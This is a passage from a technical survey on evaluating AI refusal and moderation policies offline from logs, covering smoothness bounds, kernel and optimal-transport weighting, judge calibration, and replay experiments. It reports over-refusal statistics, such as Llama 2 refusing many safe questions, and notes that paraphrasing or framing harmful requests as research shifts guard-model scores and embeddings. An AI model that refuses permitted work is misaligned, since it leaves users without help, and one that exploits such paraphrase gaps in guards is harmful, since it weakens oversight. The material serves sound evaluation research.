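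Ma and colleagues therefore set L to a high percentile, rather than the maximum, of the slopes between fitted outcomes in the overlap region. In one simulation, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile raised L from about 5 to 14. Their intervals reliably covered the true effect at the 95th percentile but could miss it at the 80th. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw value of L, but there is no general reason why the 95th should be high enough.

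An analyst cannot confirm from the log that a value of L is large enough, because the misuse rate may change faster above the cut-off than below it. This could happen if all requests for synthesis instructions score above 0.8. The analyst would need to know what kinds of requests fall on each side, or have outcomes from users who faced a higher cut-off.

The value of L also depends on how the analyst measures distance. Many classifiers can report log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of a probability p. On the probability scale, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 is as long as the step from 0.5 to 0.6, but in log-odds it is twice as long. A limit estimated from requests in the middle of the scale would therefore allow twice as much change in the band if the analyst used log-odds. Retraining the classifier can also change the distances, so a value of L that seemed reasonable for last year's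 scores may not suit this year's.

An evaluator should therefore report the bounds for several values of L and identify the value at which the decision changes. For the 0.9 cut-off, a worst-case rule stops favouring the change at L = 1.6, while minimax regret with monotonicity added favours it up to L = 3.2. Managers who disagree about the looser rule can then debate whether misuse could plausibly rise by 1.6 or 3.2 percentage points for each 0.01 of score.

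## Whether AI outputs are smooth enough for these methods

Smoothness bounds limit how much the expected outcome can change between nearby cases, so they require a measure of distance between cases. For the refusal rule, distance was the difference in classifier score. Other policy changes have no such ready measure. For example, if a service replaces its model, the new model writes different answers to the same requests. To reuse old misuse reports, an evaluator must decide which old answers resemble the new ones.

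### What counts as nearby

Similar wording does not reliably indicate similar risk. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use dangerous-sounding words and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. One edit changes "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A metric that counted changed words would place these two requests close together, and any Lipschitz constant L large enough to allow for their difference in risk would give bounds close to Manski's.

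XSTest reports that, among the 2023 models it tested, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It attributes these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. GPT-4 fully refused only 6% of the safe questions and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 was the better model because its behaviour changed more abruptly with small changes in wording. An evaluator should use a metric that tracks risk, because a good model's responses will not vary smoothly with wording.

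A classifier score reduces a text to one number. Smoothness requires only that the average misuse rate change slowly as the score changes, so two requests with the same score can carry very different risks. A perfectly calibrated score meets this condition for the label it predicts. For example, 30% of texts scoring 0.30 are harmful and 31% of texts scoring 0.31 are, so L is exactly 1. But misuse after an answer is a different outcome from a "harmful" label, and its rate may rise faster with the score.

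Rewording a text can change its score considerably. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models, which are classifiers that check a language model's responses. On a scale where 1 means safe, one guard model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Among responses that originally scored at least 0.75, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that fell on the other side of 0.5. That share was 36% to 75% for responses that scored 0.25 or less, and 24% to 83% for those in between. Paraphrasing therefore changed the label far more often on the unsafe side, which is where a refusal rule has its no-overlap region. A small language model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning.

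Noise in the score can make the average outcome smoother. Suppose the misuse rate jumps from 12% to 60% at some true level of danger, and the score equals the true level plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If requests are spread evenly around the jump, the average misuse rate rises gradually with the score, and its steepest slope is 0.48 · 0.399 / 0.05, or about 3.8. Doubling the noise halves the slope, but the score then separates dangerous requests from safe ones less well. The slope also changes if attackers learn which paraphrases score low, because they alter the mix of requests at each score.

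Embedding distance compares whole texts, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Misuse would vary slowly with this distance only if the embedding preserved the details that make an answer useful to an attacker, such as a correct quantity or a step the attacker was missing. Those details may be a small part of a long text.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether responses close to the average safe response are themselves safe. It compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so differences in topic could not produce the result, using four embedding models and two human-labelled datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response ranks above a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Closeness to the safe average gave an AUC between 0.46 and 0.55. Response length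 alone gave 0.53 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other.

The embeddings did contain information about safety. When Kadadekar used labelled unsafe responses to find the direction that separates the two groups, the AUC rose to between 0.59 and 0.74, and a fitted linear classifier reached 0.84 at best. Ordinary distance gives that direction no special weight. An evaluator could weight it more heavily, but would have to learn it from labelled answers, which come from outside the no-overlap region. Kadadekar measured distance to an average rather than between neighbours, so his results are only indirect evidence about smoothness.

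Embeddings of requests have a similar weakness. According to *Reflex-Guard* (2026), general-purpose embeddings separate harmful prompts from benign ones fairly well, and they barely change when attackers append strings of near-random characters. But presenting a harmful request as research or teaching moves its embedding into the region between the harmful and benign groups, where it can lie close to the embedding of a teacher's request.

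Human-defined categories, such as copyright or self-harm, treat all the requests in a group as near one another, so the expected outcome would have to be similar throughout each group. Categories capture some large differences in behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 runs agreed on whether the response was a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Of 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 self-harm prompts. Categories can also hide differences. Röttger and colleagues put video games and board games in one category of safe contexts, but Llama 2 without a system prompt explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft and refused to help a user beat a partner at checkers.

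A moderation team could combine categories with a score by comparing requests only if they share a policy area and language, then measuring distance by the score within each group. Requests in a group with no answered cases would keep their Manski bounds. This loses some precision, but it prevents the misuse rate for answered coding questions from narrowing the bounds for refused biology questions.

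### Kernel weights for similar responses

Importance weights for whole responses are unstable because a new model rarely writes exactly the same text as an old one. Kiyohara and colleagues replace the probability of an exact text with the probability of writing something similar. Their method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), trains a policy for choosing prompts rather than evaluating a fixed policy, but an evaluator could use the same weights in an IPS estimate.

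For a logged response s to request x, a kernel K(s′, s) gives each possible response s′ a weight that falls as its distance from s increases. The probability that a policy writes something near s is

π(φ(s) | x) = Σ_{s′} K(s′, s) · π(s′ | x),

where φ(s) stands for the neighbourhood of s. The importance weight becomes

w(φ(s), x) = π(φ(s) | x) / π₀(φ(s) | x).

DSO estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ as

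(1/n) Σᵢ w(φ(sᵢ), xᵢ) · ∇_θ log π_θ(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) · rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the observed reward. To estimate the denominator of the weight, the analyst can generate more responses with the logging policy and average their kernel values.

DSO replaces the overlap requirement with "similar sentence support", which means that π₀(φ(s) | x) > 0 wherever π(φ(s) | x) > 0. This is easier to satisfy because the old policy only has to be able to produce similar responses. But a Gaussian kernel can make it too easy, since the kernel never falls exactly to zero and the condition formally holds even if the nearest logged response is completely different. An evaluator should therefore also check how far the new policy's responses are from the logged ones.

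The estimate is biased when responses in the same neighbourhood have different outcomes and the two policies produce them in different proportions. Suppose a neighbourhood contains general safety advice, which leads to misuse 2% of the time, and full instructions, which lead to misuse 20% of the time. The old policy writes advice in 90% of cases and instructions in 10%, so its average misuse rate is 3.8%. The new policy writes each in 50% of cases, so its true rate is 11%. If the kernel treats all responses in the neighbourhood alike, and both policies are equally likely to write a response in it, the weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 3.8%. Exact weights of 0.56 for advice and 5 for instructions would give 11%.

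Kiyohara and colleagues prove that this shift within neighbourhoods is the main source of bias. Two smaller bias terms come from computing the gradient over neighbourhoods. A narrower kernel reduces all three but brings back the large weights.

The tests of DSO used simulated data and movie descriptions. In the simulation, with 1,000 candidate prompts, DSO trained on 500 records did better than the other methods trained on 8,000. The reward was a linear function of the response's embedding, so it was guaranteed to be smooth. For the movie descriptions, an unchanged Mistral 7B model wrote the text from one of 1,000 prompts, and a second model, trained on film ratings, predicted the rating used as the reward. With 50,000 records, DSO's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was about five times the average improvement from the other methods. A model's predicted rating probably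 varies more smoothly with the text than real users' reactions do, so this test also favours DSO.

DSO would not help with a fixed refusal threshold. It compares responses to the same request, and every logged response in the band from 0.8 to 0.9 is a refusal.

### Matching by optimal transport

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, can borrow from other requests because it embeds the request and response together. It uses three inputs: human-labelled responses from the old model, unlabelled responses from the new one, and a judge that grades both. The estimate is

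V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · [g\*(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)].

Here z̃ⱼ is one of N request–response pairs from the new model, zᵢ is one of n labelled pairs from the old model, g\* is the human label and ĝ is the judge's grade. As in a doubly robust estimate, the second sum corrects the judge's errors, but the weights come from distances instead of probabilities. They add up to 1 and solve an optimal transport problem, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another:

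minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ · dist(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ), with Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ = 1/N for every j and wᵢ = Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ.

Since the method places no other limit on the weights of labelled pairs, the exact solution matches each new response to its nearest labelled one. The weight wᵢ is the share of new responses whose nearest labelled pair is i. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a term that makes the problem easier to solve and spreads each match over several neighbours.

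The theory makes three assumptions:

- The old model's embeddings cover the whole region where the new model's embeddings lie.
- The judge's error depends only on the embedding and is Lipschitz with some constant L_r.
- Enough labelled responses lie near every point in the region.

If the second assumption holds, imperfect matching can bias the estimate by at most L_r times the average distance between matched pairs. Assuming that the judge's errors are smooth is weaker than assuming that the outcome itself is smooth whenever the judge already accounts for the outcome's sharpest changes.

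In the refusal example, the estimate is biased if the judge's error on the refused requests differs from its error on the nearest labelled answers. Suppose the service generates answers to the 6,000 refused requests for internal use, and the judge predicts misuse in 10% of cases, or 600. The nearest labelled answers are to requests just below the cut-off, where the judge also predicted 10% but the actual rate was 12%. OTROPE adds the 2-percentage-point difference and estimates 720 cases. If the true rate among the refused requests is 15%, the judge's error there is 5 points, and the estimate is 180 cases too low.

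Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people choose between two models' answers. They used 1,600 labelled comparisons involving Koala 13B, which stood in for the old model, to estimate how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat a pool of four other models. The true win rates were 75.5% and 60.7%. The table shows the average error in percentage points when the judge was a majority vote of five small models. The last row is for a method that applies the judge's average error on Koala's answers without any matching.

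| Representation of the text | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding reduced to 128 dimensions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Same embedding reduced to 64 dimensions | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Frequencies of words and two-word phrases | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| No matching | 12.4 | 10.8 |

Matching reduced the error in every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the representation. Word frequencies gave the best result for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the worst of the three for GPT-4. An evaluator with no labels for the new model could not have known which representation would work best.

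Coverage also varied between datasets. Xiang and colleagues compared each new response's distance to the nearest labelled response with its distance to the nearest other new response. The ratio was about 1 on Chatbot Arena. On RewardBench 2, another set of graded responses, it was between 5.7 and 5.9, and the errors were 6.6 and 8.8 points for the two targets. They also checked the density assumption but did not report testing whether the judge's errors vary smoothly, although the human labels for the new models in both datasets would have let them do so.

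Even perfect smoothness would not make these methods accurate if the new responses lie far from the old ones. Xiang and colleagues simulated an outcome that was a linear function of two quantities, plus noise, and used those same two quantities as the embedding. With 1,000 labelled records, OTROPE's average error was 0.2 for a small shift between the models, 1.0 for a medium one and 2.7 for a large one. Without matching, the errors were 2.1, 4.0 and 6.0.

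Xiang and colleagues estimate that the text embeddings effectively vary along 24 dimensions on Chatbot Arena and 29 on RewardBench 2. On Chatbot Arena, one term in the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/24), where n is the number of labels, so halving that term would take about 17 million times as many labels. The bound therefore has little practical value, although the actual error can shrink faster, for example if the judge's mistakes depend on only a few of those dimensions.

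### Random variation and real jumps

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt because they choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on his 876 prompts with four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one kind of response. When only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one kind at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

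The Lipschitz assumption concerns expected outcomes, so these flips do not violate it. Averaging over runs or over many similar prompts reduces the noise, but this may take a lot of data. If two prompts both have a true compliance rate of 50%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points with 10 runs each and 10 points with 50 runs each.

Part of the variation came from the judges. Two judges agreed on 89% of the responses they both labelled. For one model, 32% of prompts flipped according to one judge and 27% according to the other. Repeating the runs does not remove errors that a judge makes consistently.

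A difference that remains after averaging is a real change in the expected outcome. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the same harmful prompts in 10 languages through 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, 10 times each, for about 1.9 million responses. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English but 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompt explained very little of the gap. An embedding designed to match translations would place the English and Bengali versions of a prompt very close together, so no useful L could allow a difference of nearly 10 percentage points. Comparing requests only within a language avoids this problem.

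Refusal rates can also change a lot between two wordings in the same language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compared two wordings of a prefix saying that a request came from a lawyer. Out of 200 requests, a Llama model refused 11 with one wording and 12 with the other, while another model, Apertus, refused 34 and 57. The difference for Apertus is 11.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points if one treats the two sets of responses as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

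Some apparent jumps occur because a paraphrase leaves out something important. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that when a user disputed a model's answer, models appeared to abandon it 0.9% of the time with one wording, but 25% to 30% of the time with three supposedly equivalent wordings that left out an explicit request to reconsider. On closer grading, at least half of the apparent withdrawals were objections to the user's premise, such as a model saying it had no friends after a user claimed that its friends disagreed. A metric that ignored the missing request would count these prompts as near-duplicates.

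The best evidence for smoothness comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which gave models dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts and their paraphrases, with four runs of each paraphrase, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. These results are averages, so opposite shifts on different prompts could have cancelled out. That would be acceptable for estimating the average over a band of requests, but the Lipschitz bounds assume a limit on the difference between every pair of requests.

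Close pairs of accepted and refused prompts are not enough to estimate L. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested nine models on about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the researchers' "confusion" score, 41% of Mistral's refusals seriously conflicted with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. But the score increases when the tokens of the refused and accepted prompts are less alike, so it does not measure how much behaviour changes per unit of distance. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so each was recorded as either refused or accepted. A model that refuses some prompts and accepts others has to switch somewhere, so close pairs with different outcomes are unavoidable.

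### Smoothness within each action

Outcomes can jump when a response changes from a refusal to an answer, so an analyst should assume smoothness only within each action. Separating the filter's two actions does not fully achieve this, because the model may itself refuse a request that the filter lets through. For such a request, the expected misuse rate is

μ(x) = c(x) · m(x),

where c(x) is the probability that the model complies and m(x) is the misuse rate after it does.

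Suppose two requests have scores 0.01 apart, and the model complies with one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If misuse follows 15% of compliant answers to either request, the overall misuse rates μ are 13.5% and 1.5%. A Lipschitz assumption on μ would need an L of at least 12, even though the misuse rate among compliant answers, m, is the same for both requests. The service can measure the compliance rate c(x) by replaying each stored request several times, so it needs a smoothness assumption only for m(x). Partial answers need a separate category if they are common.

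OTROPE needs the same precaution. An analyst should match answers only with other answers. Otherwise, if the labelled data include refusals, the nearest neighbour of a new answer may be the old refusal of the same request, because the two pairs share the request text. The judge correctly predicts no misuse after a refusal, so its error there is zero and the match adds no correction. In the refusal example, the estimate would stay at 600 cases instead of rising to 720.

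Quality can still vary between answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. If rewording a request makes a model give wrong instructions, the answer may be less useful to an attacker.

Almost all of this evidence concerns what models write, and much of it comes from small or old models. None of these studies measured how misuse by real users differs between similar requests. Two requests with the same meaning can come from different people, and someone who has reworded a question five times to get past a filter may be more likely to misuse the answer than someone who used the same wording on the first try.

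### Checks on held-out cases

An evaluator can test a metric and a value of L by hiding some of the outcomes the service has. In the refusal example, the evaluator would pretend the cut-off was lower. Suppose the misuse rate rises evenly from 4% at a score of 0.70 to 8% at 0.78, and then to 12% at 0.80. The evaluator hides all outcomes above 0.70 and uses the rest to compute bounds for the hidden band.

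The true average in the hidden band is 6.8%. The upper bound is 4% plus L times the average distance of 0.05, so any L of at least 0.56 passes the test. But if the evaluator hides only the outcomes above 0.78, the true average is 10%, the known rate at the edge is 8% and the average distance is 0.01, so L must be at least 2. A test on a wide band can miss a steep section, so the evaluator should repeat the test with several cut-offs and keep the largest L.

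Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict whether a response would be safe. Its AUC was 0.94 in their main test. When they withheld a whole language, the AUC fell to 0.875, which is still useful. A moderation team could run the same test by withholding a policy area. Withholding random records would be much too easy a test, because each withheld record would still have close neighbours in the data.

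Classifier scores also need testing on unfamiliar traffic. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard model separately on three datasets. They report F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On ToxicChat, a set of labelled user prompts, the version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7, while the other two versions scored 70.4 and 69.3. A score that ranks familiar requests by risk may therefore rank requests on a new topic less well.

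For text, the evaluator should run the test with several embeddings and report how much the estimates differ. A wide spread, like the one in the Chatbot Arena experiment, is a strong warning. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are sound, because the embeddings may all fail to capture the same dangerous detail. The ratio of distances that Xiang and colleagues used can also reveal poor coverage. In the refusal example, the median distance from a request in the band to the nearest answered request is 0.05, while the distance to another refused request is typically less than 0.00001, a ratio in the thousands.

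The test can rule out a metric or a value of L, but it cannot confirm either for requests the service always refuses, because every hidden outcome comes from a request the old rule answered.

The tests also have little power when harms are rare. If one answer in 10,000 leads to serious misuse, a held-out band of 1,000 answers will contain no such cases about 90% of the time. Bounds computed with almost any L would then pass, even if that L is far too small for the requests above the cut-off.

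## Benchmark tests on logged language-model responses

A moderation team cannot check an estimate against outcomes it has never observed. Benchmark researchers avoid this problem by running every policy on the same prompts and grading all the responses. They treat each policy's average grade as its true value, then hide most of the grades and test how well an estimator recovers that average.

### Five policies on the same prompts

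Landesberg and Narayan tested 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's request). They compared this policy with four others: a clone with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" policy that gave deliberately confusing answers.

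GPT-5 graded every response, and its average grade for each policy counted as that policy's true value. The estimators could use GPT-5's grades for 5% to 100% of the logged responses. They could also use scores from GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much.

The table shows how often each estimator put two policies in the right order, averaged over all sample sizes and shares of GPT-5 grades. Random guessing would score 50%.

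| Estimator | Needs new responses | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | No | 38% |
| IPS with smoothed weights | No | 47% |
| Average of raw judge scores | Yes | 91% |
| Doubly robust, with smoothed weights and a calibrated judge | Yes | 94% |
| Average of calibrated judge scores | Yes | 94% |

The unhelpful policy appears in four of the ten pairs. An estimator that ranked those four correctly and guessed the other six would average 70%, so a score of 47% suggests that the weighted estimates often got even the easy comparisons wrong. The effective sample size was above 80% of the log, but this statistic does not measure coverage.

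The weighted estimates look much better when judged by the size of their errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, IPS with smoothed weights had a typical error of 0.025, about the same as the calibrated judge. That figure excludes the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies all had similar values. Smoothing biases estimates towards the old policy's value, which was close to the correct value for each of them. In this setting, an estimator that always predicts "no change" can have a small error and still be useless for choosing between policies.

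The doubly robust estimator did no better than the calibrated judge alone, because the weighted correction mostly added noise. A company that can run the new model should therefore generate new responses, including to stored requests that were refused, instead of reweighting old ones. The difficulty is then grading the new responses.

### Calibrating a judge

Calibration converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of a more trusted grade. Landesberg and Narayan fit a curve f to the logged responses that have both. The curve can never fall as the judge's score rises. Their preferred version also takes account of response length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The judge then scores the new responses, and the estimate is

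V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σⱼ [Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ)].

Here Sᵢ is the judge's score for response i, n is the number of responses and m is the number with a trusted grade Y. The curve f₋ⱼ comes from data that exclude response j. The second sum makes the same kind of correction as OTROPE, but with equal weights.

Calibration improved the estimated levels more than the rankings, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. The 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time. When all the prompts were used and GPT-5 graded only 5% of responses, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade everything.

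A calibration curve fitted to one mix of good and bad responses can be wrong for another. Suppose a judge in the refusal example flags 80% of the answers that would lead to misuse and 5% of the others. Just below the cut-off, where 12% of answers lead to misuse, a flagged answer has a 69% chance of misuse and an unflagged one has a 3% chance. If the true rate in the band is 15%, the judge flags 16.25% of answers there. Applying the chances from just below the cut-off to those answers and the unflagged ones gives a calibrated estimate of 13.5%, or about 810 cases instead of 900.

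An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen method, uses the judge's error rates directly:

(16.25% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 15%.

This gives the right answer if the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in the band as below it. In a separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan found that calibration was off by 0.14 when one outcome made up 30% of the calibration data but 51% of the test data, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.01 of the truth. But when the two mixes matched, the Rogan–Gladen estimate's typical error was more than three times that of calibration. A moderation team has good reason to expect a different mix above the cut-off, so it should compute both estimates.

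### The transport audit and refusals

The transport audit checks whether a curve fitted to the old policy's responses still works for a new policy. The evaluator obtains trusted grades for perhaps 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and tests whether

E_π[Y − f(S)] = 0.

This average equals the error in the calibrated estimate of the new policy's value. In the benchmark, the clone, the changed prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed because its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The curve matched judge scores to the quality of ordinary answers, but deliberately confusing answers with the same scores were much worse. The policy still ranked last, but an evaluator who relied on its estimated value would have thought it much better than it was.

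A refusal also fails to give users what they asked for, although it may be the right response. A stricter rule replaces ordinary answers with refusals, which may be rare in the data used to fit the curve. Suppose the judge overrates refusals by 0.31 and the new rule refuses an extra 10% of requests. The policy's estimated value would then be 0.031 too high. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.02 and would usually fail to detect an error of that size. An audit of 100 responses that were all refusals would easily detect the 0.31 error.

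There is some evidence that language-model judges overrate refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that these judges rated refusals citing safety or ethics significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for refusals citing a technical limit, such as a lack of real-time data. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites another analysis by Pasch, of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

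The audit in the Arena benchmark used GPT-5's grades as the trusted ones, so it could not detect a preference that GPT-5 shared with the cheap judge. If both overrate refusals, the audit will pass. Ratings from real users would better measure how much refusals inconvenience them, but they are a poor guide to whether a refusal was right, because people who want help with an attack will also dislike being refused. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated answers. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction alone would therefore favour a model that invents answers over one that refuses. A team needs separate labels for whether the request was legitimate, whether the response was safe and whether it helped.

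A model should not grade its own responses without an audit. Landesberg and Narayan found that the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

### Replay combined with a small experiment

Trusted grades can also be biased when graders choose which model they use. A reader who likes short texts may choose a model known for concise summaries and then rate it highly, so the reader's taste is a hidden common cause of both the choice and the rating. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to remove this bias by replaying models on stored requests and running a small experiment that assigns models at random.

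Let X be the request, A the model, M the text it writes and Y the outcome. U stands for unrecorded facts about the user. The experiment supplies a scoring rule, the average outcome for a given request and text:

r\*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, experiment].

Replay shows which texts model a would write. The theorem states that the model's expected outcome on request x is

q(x, a) = E[r\*(x, M)], with M drawn from replays of model a on x.

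The ordinary logs do not appear in this formula. They can reduce the estimation error, but even an unlimited number of them cannot replace the experiment. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- **Randomisation.** The experiment assigns models independently of users' hidden traits.
- **Valid replay.** A replayed model writes what it would have written in deployment, and the experiment could have produced the same texts.
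- **Stable outcomes.** For the same request, text and user, outcomes follow the same distribution in the logs, the experiment and later use.
- **No hidden influence on the text.** Once the request and model are fixed, users' hidden traits do not affect what the model writes.
- **Matching requests.** The experiment uses the same population of requests as the one the evaluator cares about.

The set-up also requires the model to affect the outcome only through its text, which rules out effects of speed or price.

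Jin and Syrgkanis note that the fourth assumption fails in multi-turn chat. A user with a hidden harmful aim will steer the conversation towards it, so the aim affects what the model writes later. Valid replay also fails for whole conversations, because the stored follow-up messages are replies to the old model. Randomisation can still hold if the service assigns one model for the whole conversation. Stable outcomes and matching requests can hold too, but both would fail if attackers sought out the new model. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by treating the conversation so far as the request and judging only the next response, but this measures the value of one response rather than of the new policy.

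The valid-replay assumption includes a form of overlap. For a refusal rule, the relevant choice is between answering and refusing, rather than between models. If the experiment never answers requests in the band, it provides no scoring rule for those answers, and replay alone cannot identify their value. If it answers some of them, a simple average of the randomised outcomes already identifies the misuse rate. Replay then helps by letting the evaluator use the outcome of one answer to score similar answers that no user received.

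### Results for summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of fitting the scoring rule. One benchmark had 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with language-model grades for four types of reader. They measured the regret from using the model that each estimator recommended for an article. The table compares the results from the experiment's data alone with those from the best method that also used logs.

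| Logged records | Randomised records | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Logs helped when the experiment had 20 records and made almost no difference when it had 200. Small differences in this table mean little. The experiment-only method does not use logs, so the drop in its regret from 0.0170 to 0.0140 was presumably due to chance.

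Using the biased logs alone gave a surprisingly low average regret of 0.0125. When Jin and Syrgkanis redefined the outcome so that it rose steeply once a summary was nearly perfect, average regret rose to 0.0477 for logs alone, 0.0423 for the best method that pooled logs with the experiment, and 0.0376 for the experiment alone. This is relevant to misuse because harm may also rise steeply once an answer contains the last missing step.

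The other benchmark used software fixes by coding agents. One method learned a compact description of each fix from logged data, then used the experiment to score it. It did slightly better than the log-based methods when the outcome depended only on qualities such as the size and focus of the change. This advantage disappeared as the outcome gave more weight to whether the fix worked. With full weight on whether the fix worked, the method's regret was 0.0415 higher than that of the better log-based method. The description had kept information about qualities such as size and focus but lost most of the information about whether the fix worked. A moderation team that learns its features from politeness or quality ratings could similarly lose the information that predicts misuse.

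In both benchmarks, Jin and Syrgkanis created the logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs under rules they chose. The results compare estimators when the assumptions hold, but do not show that those assumptions hold on a real service.

### Conversations and agents

Weights multiply over the turns of a conversation, as they do over the tokens of a response:

w = ∏ₜ π(Aₜ | Hₜ) / π₀(Aₜ | Hₜ),

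where Hₜ is everything said before action Aₜ. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel, provided that users respond to the same history in the same way under both policies. Suppose a user makes three requests in the band and the service answers each with an independent probability of 5%. Only one such conversation in 8,000 receives three answers, and its weight is 20³ = 8,000. If the service made one random draw for the whole conversation, the weight would be 20.

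The weights are far larger when the action at each turn is free text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied language-model agents, which take a series of actions such as searching a website and clicking on a product. In their four test environments, the probability ratios for whole episodes spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

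Their alternative is a world model, which simulates how the environment responds. It turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. The new agent receives a converted version of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then produces the numbers for the next observation. These two steps repeat until the episode ends, and another part of the system predicts the reward. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many simulated episodes.

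The system also steers the simulation towards pages where the new agent's later actions would be likely. A perfect simulator would not need this, because a real website's response does not depend on what the agent is likely to do next. But removing the steering lowered the rank correlation on an online shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run.

Across six comparisons, the world model's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' true performance. The next best method, self-normalised importance weighting, averaged 0.48, and plain importance weighting averaged −0.61. Five of the comparisons used only five policies each, all made from one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. The 95% interval for one of these five comparisons ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

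Telling a competent agent from a random one is also much easier than comparing two versions of a refusal rule. Liu and colleagues measured only rankings, but the managers in the refusal example need to know whether misuse exceeds the break-even rate of 20%.

Simulated outcomes are more credible where the effects of an action are well understood. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict patients' blood potassium and sodium after doses that doctors had not given. Adding these predictions to hospital records improved off-policy estimates when the old and new dosing policies differed substantially, but further predictions eventually stopped helping. Doctors know a great deal about how potassium affects the blood, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what users will do with an answer about toxins.

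### A pilot with real users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a health-coaching chatbot used by seven students, who rated 280 of its 350 responses. The policies decided only whether to use a tool, such as web search or code, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Like the choice between answering and refusing, this small set of actions kept the importance weights manageable. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the clipping limit of 50.

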